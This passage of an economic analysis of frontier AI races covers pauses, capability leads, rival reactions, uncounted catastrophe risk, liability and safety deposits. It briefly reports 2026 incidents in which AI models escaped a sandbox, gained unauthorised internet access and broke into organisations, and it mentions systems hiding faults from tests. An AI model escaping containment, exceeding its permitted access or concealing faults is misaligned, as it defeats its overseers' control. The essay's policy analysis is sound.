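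The disagreement comes from two assumptions: the calibration keeps the rate of safety learning constant, and a pause leaves the most capable system running. At three quarters of the scale, a pause would reduce risk only if safety research went more than three times as fast while it lasted. Very capable AI assistants might make that possible. Withdrawing the dangerous system would also help, since it would end the system's state hazard, the risk that builds up for as long as it runs. A late pause that neither speeds up safety research enough nor withdraws the system could be worse than carrying on.

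### How far the frontier would slip

The larger a leading developer's lead, the longer its pause would keep the frontier from advancing. The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, offers a way to measure that lead. It combines results from many tests into one score, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals a little under a month of progress.

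In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 and the next model scored 165, a lead worth less than two months. By November the lead was gone, since GPT-6.2 Astra only matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*. On a rival scorecard from the company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 had just overtaken a Google model on that scorecard.

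The lead changes often. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much longer than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes since February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks.

Changes in the top model make the leading companies look more interchangeable than they are, because the new top model often comes from the same company as the old one. Epoch AI's table lists 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and ten of them came from OpenAI. Google took the lead twice and lost it within about three weeks both times. Anthropic took it in June 2026.

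The time rivals took to match each of OpenAI's ten records is a better guide to what would have happened if OpenAI had stopped. Based on the scores and release dates in the table, the median is about three and a half months. Other companies matched GPT-5 Pro's record in only six weeks but took seven months to match o3's. These intervals are rough because the scores have error ranges of several points. For example, xAI came within 0.2 points of o3 in less than three months, which could reasonably count as a match.

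Public scores also miss models that companies haven't released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos was as good at cyberattacks or slightly better. Anyone judging by released models would have thought OpenAI was ahead. Because of unreleased models, the leader may be further ahead than public scores suggest, or a rival may have already caught up.

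Rivals also learn from the leader, so they would catch up more slowly if it stopped. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project puts the current gap at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if all American development halted, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use American algorithms. If only one American company stopped, its rivals could still learn from the others, so its absence would probably slow them much less.

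Multiplying these delays by the value of a month gives a rough idea of what the leader could achieve by stopping. The table is an illustration that uses Gan's scenario inputs of 75 and 25 percent as starting points and assumes that all the danger depends on the most advanced system.

| Basis for the delay | Delay to the frontier | Fall in risk from 75% | Fall in risk from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tie in November 2026 | None | None | None |
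| The two-point gap in September 2026 | 1.7 months | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Median time to match an OpenAI record | 3.5 months | 8.4 points | 4.6 points |

If danger instead adds up across three equal labs, and only the leader arrives 1.7 months later, risk falls by only about 1.2 or 0.7 points. The table also assumes that a delay today would last in full until the takeoff begins. The leader would probably make up some of the lost time, since it could restart with more compute than it had when it stopped.

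A small lead today could still matter a great deal later. In Gan's scenario, progress is so fast near the end that when the leader completes the takeoff, a rival two months behind has covered only 60 percent of the capability scale. At that point, the leader's system would surpass every human scientist and the rival's would not.

### Compute that piles up during a pause

Opponents of a pause argue that it only postpones the danger and may make it worse. Chip factories and data centres would keep expanding, so labs could run far larger experiments once research restarted. Companies might also use the pause to prepare training data, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project itself worries about this "dry tinder" and expects that the collapse of a long international pause could set off a very fast takeoff. If scarce compute would otherwise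 have kept progress slow, the pause could even create a dangerous sprint.

In Gan's model, a year-long pause lowers risk from 75 to 40 percent if compute stops growing during it. If compute instead keeps doubling every six months, labs restart with four times as much and do research twice as fast. They then complete the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays its completion by only about five months. Risk falls to about 52 percent, a figure Gan does not report but which follows from his formulas. The extra compute therefore cancels about a third of the pause's benefit.

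The pause still helps because researchers keep what they learned during it. But the model may overstate how much pauses help. In the model, a given gain in capability carries the same step hazard however quickly labs make it, but one large jump to an unfamiliar system could be more dangerous than several small steps. If so, a sudden restart would add a danger that the 52 percent figure doesn't include.

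Labs could avoid a sudden restart by resuming slowly. They would have more compute after a year's pause, so using 12.5 percent of it for research would take as many chips as using 50 percent did before. The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter limit, requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results they must publish. For international pauses, which could last years, it has proposed a mutual threat to destroy computing capacity if the deal breaks down. It considers such measures less important for a domestic slowdown of about a year.

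These remedies depend on a government that can enforce them. A developer that pauses alone can promise to restart slowly, but by then it may have fallen behind and have four times its old compute to use for catching up.

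## How rivals react when one developer speeds up or slows down

For example, in a race among three firms where only the first to arrive matters, total catastrophe risk starts at 16.7 percent. One firm then hurries, which leaves it with a 12 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, compared with 20 percent for each of its two rivals. This raises total risk by less than 0.3 of a point, to 16.9 percent. If the rivals respond by cutting their own precautions until each carries a 22 percent risk, total risk rises by another 1.2 points, to 18.2 percent. The rivals' reaction adds more than four times as much risk as the first firm's hurry.

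The rivals might instead slow down. If the firm's lead convinced them that they had lost, and they used the time for testing until each carried an 18 percent risk, total risk would be 15.7 percent, lower than before anyone hurried. A firm that counts only its direct effect can therefore misjudge how much risk it adds, and even whether it adds any.

### What makes a rival react

Most models assume that rivals react because they fear losing the prize. In the model of Bova and colleagues, a firm that cuts safety encourages its competitors to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same reaction as an argument against racing. If racing makes the other side more likely to race, holding back may be the better choice, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, which treats the other side's choice as fixed.

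Whether a developer gains by holding back depends on how much its choice changes the rival's chance of racing. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing when the first side races, racing gives the first side 1.3 on average. Holding back gives it more only if that lowers the rival's chance of racing from 90 percent to below about 57 percent.

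Companies make plans that depend on their rivals. Semafor reported that under Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that a rival's position affects the decision to pause, but it doesn't show how much one company speeds up in response to another.

A higher risk of catastrophe might itself make people hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that individuals become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it. If company leaders behave similarly, one firm's haste could make the others less careful even if they did not care about winning the race.

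When one developer demonstrates a new capability, rivals also learn that it is possible, so they can spend heavily on reaching it with less fear of wasting the money. What they do next may depend on how far behind they are. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models two competitors who trade safety against performance. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, the added risk from close races outweighs the benefit of reduced competition, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge is often safer.

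The leading AI companies are close in capability, so news of a rival's progress could dangerously spur them to speed up. But how quickly they catch up with one another is weak evidence that this happens. The rival that matched GPT-5 Pro's record after six weeks, for example, had probably started work on its model long before it saw the record.

Emery and colleagues also discuss the Manhattan Project, where the American government put development ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Citing Daniel Ellsberg, they add that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Evidence that a rival has fallen behind may not be enough to slow a race.

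Rivals can also copy methods, and the best evidence for this is what Anthropic redacted from a public report on its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

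According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the redacted details would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He also called the material commercially sensitive. Any company would keep such information from its competitors, so the redactions are only partial evidence that Anthropic fears the danger of being copied. Rivals still learned that a twofold speed-up is possible, but not the method.

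Copying can also weaken the incentive to lead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others, and each would bear all the added hazard from its own research. In Gan's calibration, the labs would then cut research to 0.06 percent of their compute, the share that is best for them as a group. Gan warns that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

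The last way one company's speed-up can affect its rivals is through money and people. A breakthrough at one company may persuade investors to back its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives valuations of about 30 times annual revenue for Anthropic, 75 times for OpenAI and 800 times for xAI. Though out of date, these figures show that investors were paying for a very large future market. They do not show whether one company's speed-up increases or reduces its rivals' funding.

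The evidence on talent is anecdotal. Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about existential threats, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Departing staff may therefore push a company towards caution. Whether researchers also move to the fastest company, and whether its rivals speed up to keep them, is mostly guesswork.

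### One lab slows down

Gan uses his takeoff model to test what happens when one lab slows down alone. Three labs each spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, and Gan assumes a total risk of 75 percent. One lab then commits to spending only 0.06 percent. Its two rivals' best response is to slow from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls to 57 percent. A common rule holding all three labs to 0.06 percent would cut risk to 6 percent, so one lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would.

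| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk under a common rule | Part of the rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the 18-point fall in the first row comes from the restrained lab, whose third of the hazard almost disappears. Gan's formulas imply that risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent if the lab's rivals had stayed at 50 percent. Their reaction lowers risk by only about four more points. Cutting research from 50 to 35 percent delays the rivals by only about two months.

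If all the danger came from the most advanced system, the restrained lab's own cut would not reduce risk, and the same reaction from its rivals would lower risk only from 75 to about 71 percent.

Rivals' reactions depend on what they stand to win and lose. In the model, every lab keeps a stake, B, if there is no catastrophe, and one lab also wins a prize, Π. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5. When one of the three labs nearly stops, each of the other two has its chance of winning rise from 33 to about 49 percent. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a further month's lead also raises its chance of winning by more than before, which is a reason to speed up.

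When the labs are nearly level, rivals slow down in response to a small slowdown if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where N is the number of labs, and they speed up if Π/B is smaller than that. The condition comes from the gain that a month's lead brings, measured as a fraction of what the lab already expects to receive:

κ × Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

Here p is the lab's chance of winning and κ is how strongly the contest rewards arriving early. When a rival slows down, p rises. If N labs are evenly matched, so that p is 1/N, a rise in p makes the whole expression smaller when Π/B is above N(N − 2) and larger when it is below.

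With two labs, N(N − 2) is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow. For rivals to slow, the prize must be more than 3 times the stake with three labs, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. Gan's calibration has three labs and a prize of exactly 3 times the stake, so his labs do not react to a small change by one of them. They react to a large one because, at these values, the gain from a month's lead is highest when p is one third and shrinks if p moves far from that in either direction.

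If the prize is large enough, labs copy each other, so one lab's slowdown or speed-up spreads to the others. If the prize is smaller, rivals partly offset any one lab's change in speed. A developer who argues that its restraint would spread should therefore accept that its racing spreads too, at least while the labs are nearly level.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it, and rivals know for certain what the restrained lab has committed to. In practice, a company would have to convince its rivals of its commitment.

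### When speed comes out of the safety budget

In Gan's model, faster research takes compute away from customers and leaves safety spending unchanged. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, faster research takes resources away from safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can work. Each firm spends a fraction x of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of arriving first is its share of all the spending on speed, and if it does arrive first, the chance of doom is x. The prize is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 1. With N equal firms, each firm's expected payoff is

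(1 − x)/N − x.

The first term is a firm's chance of winning a safe race, and the second is the risk of doom, which the firm bears whoever wins. When no firm can gain by shifting a little money between speed and safety, x is (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

| Firms | Budget spent on speed, and risk of doom | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 27.3% | −0.09 |
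| 5 | 28.6% | −0.14 |

When another firm joins the race, each firm becomes less likely to win if it stays careful, and more of the danger comes from other firms. Each firm therefore spends more of its budget on speed, which raises the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same shift towards speed in their fuller model.

The critical market size in the example is three firms. With four, each would be better off if nobody could build AGI, but none of them gains by leaving. A firm that stays expects to lose 0.09. If it quits while the others carry on, it has no chance at the prize and expects to lose 0.27, the whole risk of doom. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of the paper, explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

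A credible slowdown by one developer can lead its rival to slow down too. Suppose one of two firms commits to spending 10 percent of its budget on speed instead of 20. The rival is now more likely to finish first, so it gains less from extra speed, and its own carelessness would cause more of the total risk. Its best response is to cut its spending on speed to about 15.5 percent. The risk of doom falls from 20 to 13.3 percent. The restrained firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.38.

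If the rival did not react, the restrained firm's payoff would fall to 0.13. Once the rival had slowed, the restrained firm would gain by breaking its promise, because its best choice would then be about 18 percent. The rival therefore has good reason to doubt the promise unless something makes it hard to break.

In the paper's model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. The example leaves out this reversal because its risk depends only on how a firm splits its budget. The Harris School article says that extra resources may improve safety in markets with few firms, because developers can then spend more on both safety and capability. It also says that a cautious public project could make private competitors more careful. In that case, an additional developer would lower the risk.

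Both models predict that more developers mean more danger, at least in the cases Gan calculated. In Gan's model, labs keep their own compute when another lab joins, and the harm comes from having less time to learn about safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the harm comes from firms moving money out of safety. Their model also predicts that rivals will follow a credible slowdown, whereas in Gan's the response depends on the size of the prize. Only their model lets firms race at a loss. The lowest payoff in Gan's model is zero, so his labs are never worse off than if nobody had built the technology.

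Mattias Polborn, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had reached the opposite conclusion about extra firms in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, the players' unsafe activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises because there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. One likely reason is that each player's chance of winning the prize shrinks as more compete, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for it. Adding firms can evidently raise or lower risk, depending on how a model represents the prize and the danger.

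### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Two leading companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, which offers a first, rough check on these predictions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28.

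On August 31, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's lead, as models of racing would predict, but it also had its own reason to stop, because its AI models had broken into three organisations. It may also have begun its pause before OpenAI announced one.

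OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown software flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access before restarting.

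Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's pause. Such a release takes months to prepare, so the launch does not show that Anthropic was taking advantage of the pause.

The pauses were probably too short to provoke a visible reaction from rivals. Even if the September pause delayed OpenAI by the full 11 days, Gan's calibration implies that its chance of winning a three-way contest would fall only from 33.3 to about 32.7 percent. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a lasting commitment makes rivals slow down, but OpenAI restarted once it had made its repairs.

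The September pledges got a clearer response. On September 12, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators inside Anthropic employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to use external auditors or evaluators, a looser promise that doesn't specify employee-level access.

Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge by October 15. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has started to receive employee-like access, and that Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The choice of Accenture drew criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argues against such commercial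 ties in an open letter.

OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16, nine weeks after Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. He suspects OpenAI is backing away from the pledge, since the company presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge.

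Relations with evaluators were already tense by then. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost.

A rival matched Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators on the same day but, if Mowshowitz is right, had only partly carried it out two months later. Even fully carrying it out would reveal little about the rival's speed, because a company can admit evaluators and keep racing. Amodei's essay also called for the industry to coordinate its pace, but admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to on its own.

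METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled does not show that the company ignored its chief executive's essay calling for a slowdown. The comparison starts in October 2025, and METR assessed the company around the time of the essay, too early to see much effect. A proper test would compare how each company divided its compute before and after a rival slowed down. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and its rivals have the same reasons to keep theirs private.

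## Why a developer counts only part of the risk it adds

When a developer decides how fast to go, it weighs what it gains from speed against the part of the added risk that it counts. It may count too little because it ignores losses to rival firms or to everyone outside the industry. It may also face damages larger than everything it owns, give little weight to harm that is years away, or underestimate the risk. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

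### What one percentage point of risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) puts a dollar value on the danger the way American regulators do for other dangers. Federal agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US output per person, but avoiding the risk protects all the remaining years of a life, perhaps 40 or more. For about 340 million Americans, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion.

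The owners of an AI company lose much less from the same percentage point of risk. By November 2026, OpenAI had closed the first part of a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to people familiar with the deal cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. If a catastrophe would leave the company worthless, one percentage point costs its owners $12.5 billion, about 1 part in 2,700 of the cost to Americans. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Bloomberg reported OpenAI was seeking in September, it would have been 1 part in 2,400.

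Anthropic's owners are in much the same position. The company was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (The Irish Times, 2026). The table shows how the share of the risk that OpenAI's owners bear shrinks as more people are counted.

| Whose losses count | Cost of one percentage point | Part borne by OpenAI's owners |
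|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's owners | $12.5 billion | All |
| Owners of OpenAI and Anthropic | $25.5 billion | 1 in 2 |
| Americans alive today | $34 trillion | 1 in 2,700 |
| Americans alive today and one future generation | $102 trillion | 1 in 8,200 |
| Everyone alive today, valued like Americans | $800 trillion | 1 in 64,000 |

The row with a future generation follows one of Jones's variations, which adds as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice the value of an average American's remaining life. His main calculation ignores future generations. All the rows assume that everyone dies. If a catastrophe killed one American in ten and still destroyed OpenAI, the owners' part would rise to 1 in 270.

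Under Jones's model, counting so little of the risk would also reduce spending on safety. His baseline assumes that extinction risk is 1 percent and that spending could remove half of it. By his approximation, the first dollar spent on reducing that risk brings about three dollars of benefit, and the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. A decision maker who counted less than a third of the benefit would therefore spend nothing. AI companies do spend on safety, partly because customers want reliable products and partly because some precautions are far cheaper than the model assumes.

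The 15.8 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in a third of them the best level of spending was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The $34 trillion figure is more robust because it depends only on the value of a life and the number of people.

A company also keeps only part of the benefit its technology creates, so ignoring the effects on outsiders could make it move too slowly as well as too fast. If advanced AI doubled US output, which is about $31 trillion a year, having it a month earlier would be worth $2.6 trillion, the same as cutting extinction risk by 0.08 of a percentage point. In Gan's scenarios, total risk falls by 0.4 to 0.7 of a point when one of three labs arrives a month later. The scenarios use assumed rather than measured probabilities, but the effect would have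 to be at least five times smaller before the uncounted benefits outweighed the uncounted harm.

### Rivals, customers and strangers

Models of AI races, including Gan's, concentrate on losses to rival developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players who would suffer the same loss in a catastrophe. Each player counts only its own loss, while someone deciding for both would count the two losses together. So even a player that waits until the prize covers its own expected loss deploys earlier than is best for the two combined.

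The losses that AI companies impose on each other are the smallest part of the risk they add but don't count. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the new company would count all the losses that each now imposes on the other, but it would still bear only 1 part in 1,300 of the losses to Americans. Shared ownership already has some of the same effect as a merger. Google competes with Anthropic and is among its largest shareholders. Nvidia joined Anthropic's latest fundraising and has put about $30 billion into OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

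Two governments racing each other would each count more of the risk than a developer does. An American government that cared about its citizens would count all of the $34 trillion at stake for them. Someone deciding for the United States and China together would add about $140 trillion for China's 1.4 billion people, if their lives are valued the same as Americans'. The combined total of about $174 trillion is still less than a quarter of the $800 trillion at stake for the world, so most of the possible loss would go uncounted.

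*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that markets do more to prevent accidents that hurt customers than accidents that hurt bystanders, because a company whose product injures its customers loses their business. This makes the company careful even without a lawsuit. But someone who dies in a pandemic that an AI model helped to start may never have paid the developer anything.

A company can also choose to count more of the risk than its finances require. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest alongside profit, and The Irish Times reports that the company warned investors not to see their shares in "purely transactional terms". But the legal form doesn't set how much weight the public interest gets, and outsiders can't check how much weight directors gave it in any particular decision.

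### Damages a company could not pay

Courts can make a company take strangers' losses into account by ordering it to pay for them, but only up to the value of what it owns. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, its owners lose nothing more if the harm gets worse. Economists call a defendant that owes more than it owns "judgment-proof", and the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed the problem in the 1980s.

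Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash after its listing, enough to pay $10 million each for 23,000 deaths. If a court could seize the whole company at its full market value, the money would cover 130,000 deaths. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion at the same rate, and the shareholders would bear at most 13 percent of it. The amount a court could collect would probably be closer to the cash, since the company's shares would lose much of their value after it caused a pandemic.

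A government might also rescue a developer that it depended on, and a company that expects a rescue has even less to lose.

After an extinction, even a developer with unlimited money would pay no damages, because nobody would be left to sue it, judge the case or receive the money. A law that makes developers pay for catastrophes, however strict, therefore cannot make them pay for extinction.

### Losses that come later

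Investors in a risky company might discount the future at 10 percent a year, while Jones uses a rate of about 1 percent. A dollar lost in a catastrophe ten years from now counts as 39 cents today at the investors' rate and about 90 cents at his, so the investors give the loss less than half the weight he does.

But investors discount the prize too. If the prize and the catastrophe would come at the same time, discounting shrinks both equally and doesn't affect the choice. It encourages speed only when the gains come first, as they would if a company earned money from AI models for years before its systems became dangerous. Over the 18 months of Gan's full-speed takeoff, the difference between the two discount rates reduces the weight investors give to a loss at the end by only about 12 percent.

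Managers may have a shorter time horizon than the company. The listing gave each of Anthropic's co-founders shares worth more than $20 billion on paper. A founder who sells before the danger arrives loses money from it only if buyers take the danger into account and pay less for the shares.

### The most optimistic developer

A developer that counted every loss could still race if it thought the risk was low. When several developers can each act alone, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk tends to make the decision. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

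An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A new system would add 10 percentage points to total risk if anyone released it. Each developer honestly estimates that figure, with a typical error of four points in either direction, and releases the system if its estimate is below five. A single developer would release it by mistake about 11 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so rises to 43 percent with five developers and 67 percent with ten. The estimates are correct on average, but the lowest of five averages only a little above the release threshold.

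Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that a developer in this situation give weight to the others' judgment. If four competitors could release a similar system and have all held back, their restraint is evidence that the fifth has made a mistake.

The curse is weaker when developers make the same errors. Researchers at the leading companies read the same papers and often move between companies, so their estimates probably differ less than independent guesses would. That makes the most optimistic company less of an outlier, but it also means they could all be wrong together.

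The curse does not easily explain the present race, given what developers say in public. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 25 percent, which is not an optimistic estimate, yet his company is among the fastest. A developer could hold that view of total risk and still underestimate the risk it adds. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones imagines each lab reasoning that it may be safer than the others and so should be part of the race.

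*Strategic Preemption* gives a formula for the effect of this belief. A player who thinks its system is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the player's loss from a catastrophe. If the player would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe and thinks its system is two percentage points more likely to be safe, the extra incentive is 20 units. The paper calls this a case of the unilateralist's curse, although the player's mistake is as much about its rival's system as about its own release.

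Under the formula, this reason to hurry grows as a developer cares more about catastrophe, so making an overconfident developer count more of the loss can make it hurry more.

### The people who decide would die too

The main objection to the figure of 1 in 2,700 is that executives, not shareholders, set a company's pace from day to day. Executives and their families would die in an extinction like everyone else, and no bankruptcy law would limit that loss. The prospect of more money is a weak answer to this objection, because a founder with $20 billion can already buy almost anything, and another $20 billion would add little to his life. In earlier work, Jones found that life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so it can make sense for a rich society to slow or even stop a dangerous technology. The same reasoning should make a billionaire cautious.

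Founders may hope for longer lives as well as money. Jones also found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Suppose a 45-year-old founder expects to live 40 more years without advanced AI and 80 more with it, if it doesn't kill him. If he counts only years of life, he should accept up to a 50% chance of death, because a 50% chance of 80 more years is worth the same as a certain 40.

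This gives the founder a reason to want the technology eventually, but hardly any reason to want it a month sooner. If his chance of dying from other causes is 0.4 percent a year, waiting a month raises his chance of missing the longer life by about 0.03 of a percentage point. In Gan's scenarios, with their assumed probabilities, the same delay by one lab lowers everyone's catastrophe risk by at least ten times that amount. A founder who believed these numbers and cared only about his own survival would slow down. For an 80-year-old with a 6 percent annual chance of dying, the added risk from waiting a month would be about as large as the reduction in catastrophe risk.

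Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He accepts high risks for the sake of people alive today. But in many of the cases he models, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, danger itself may make people less careful with their lives by making them more impatient, an effect that the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) describe. Someone who may not be alive in ten years has less reason to make sacrifices for that time.

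In a simplified calculation, a person who expects to live 40 more years and discounts the future at 1 percent a year values that time as much as about 33 undiscounted years. If other people's choices create a 25 percent chance of extinction over the next decade, the figure falls to about 26 years. At 75 percent it falls to about 11, so the person has a third as much to lose as they would without that risk.

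The effect is modest at the lower risk and large at the higher one. It also depends on who causes the risk, because only risk that a founder cannot control makes his future worth less whatever he does. If he could remove the risk by slowing down, it remains a reason to slow down. Impatience therefore matters most for founders who believe that their rivals have already made a catastrophe likely.

A founder who fears for his own life counts only one of the hundreds of millions of lives at risk, but even slight concern for other people would outweigh that fear. If he valued a stranger's life at a hundred-thousandth of his own, the deaths of 340 million Americans would count for 3,400 times as much as his own death. Few people do this calculation when they make decisions, but anyone with ordinary feelings for others probably counts far more of the loss than the company's finances alone would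 imply. If such a person still races, the more likely explanation is that he thinks his own speed adds little risk, or even reduces it.

### Liability, insurance and shared prizes

Liability works well for disasters that a company could afford to pay for. A developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to find out which precautions are worthwhile, so no regulator has to decide that in advance. Liability works badly for disasters larger than the company's assets, and it cannot cover extinction. It also does little to restrain a developer that is sure nothing will go wrong.

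*Strategic Preemption* tries to avoid the limits by collecting the money in advance. A developer would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian and forfeit the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The custodian would act before any catastrophe, so someone would still be there to enforce the penalty.

Suppose development costs 10 units, each of two players would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. By the paper's formula, a player without a deposit deploys once the technology is worth about 11 units, but the two players together would do better to wait until it is worth 233. A deposit of 100 units raises the player's threshold to 22. Raising it to 233 takes a deposit of 2,000 units, twice what each player would lose in a catastrophe.

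The paper concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits still help. The formula may also overstate the deposit needed, because it assumes that a player loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas the proposed rule takes it for any deployment without a certificate. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 200 units would be enough in this example.

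The paper argues that a deposit aimed at survivable disasters might also deter extinction, because the same faults could cause either and a developer cannot tell beforehand which it would get. This is plausible for ordinary carelessness but less convincing for a system able to hide its faults until nobody can stop it, since such a system might also pass the test for a certificate. The paper also acknowledges that if the winner of the race takes everything, a developer may rationally give up its deposit to win.

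Jones mentions a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to fund safety research. Like a deposit, a tax collects money before any disaster, and it needs no certificate. But a careful developer would pay the same tax per chip as a careless one, so the tax would discourage using many chips more than it would discourage carelessness.

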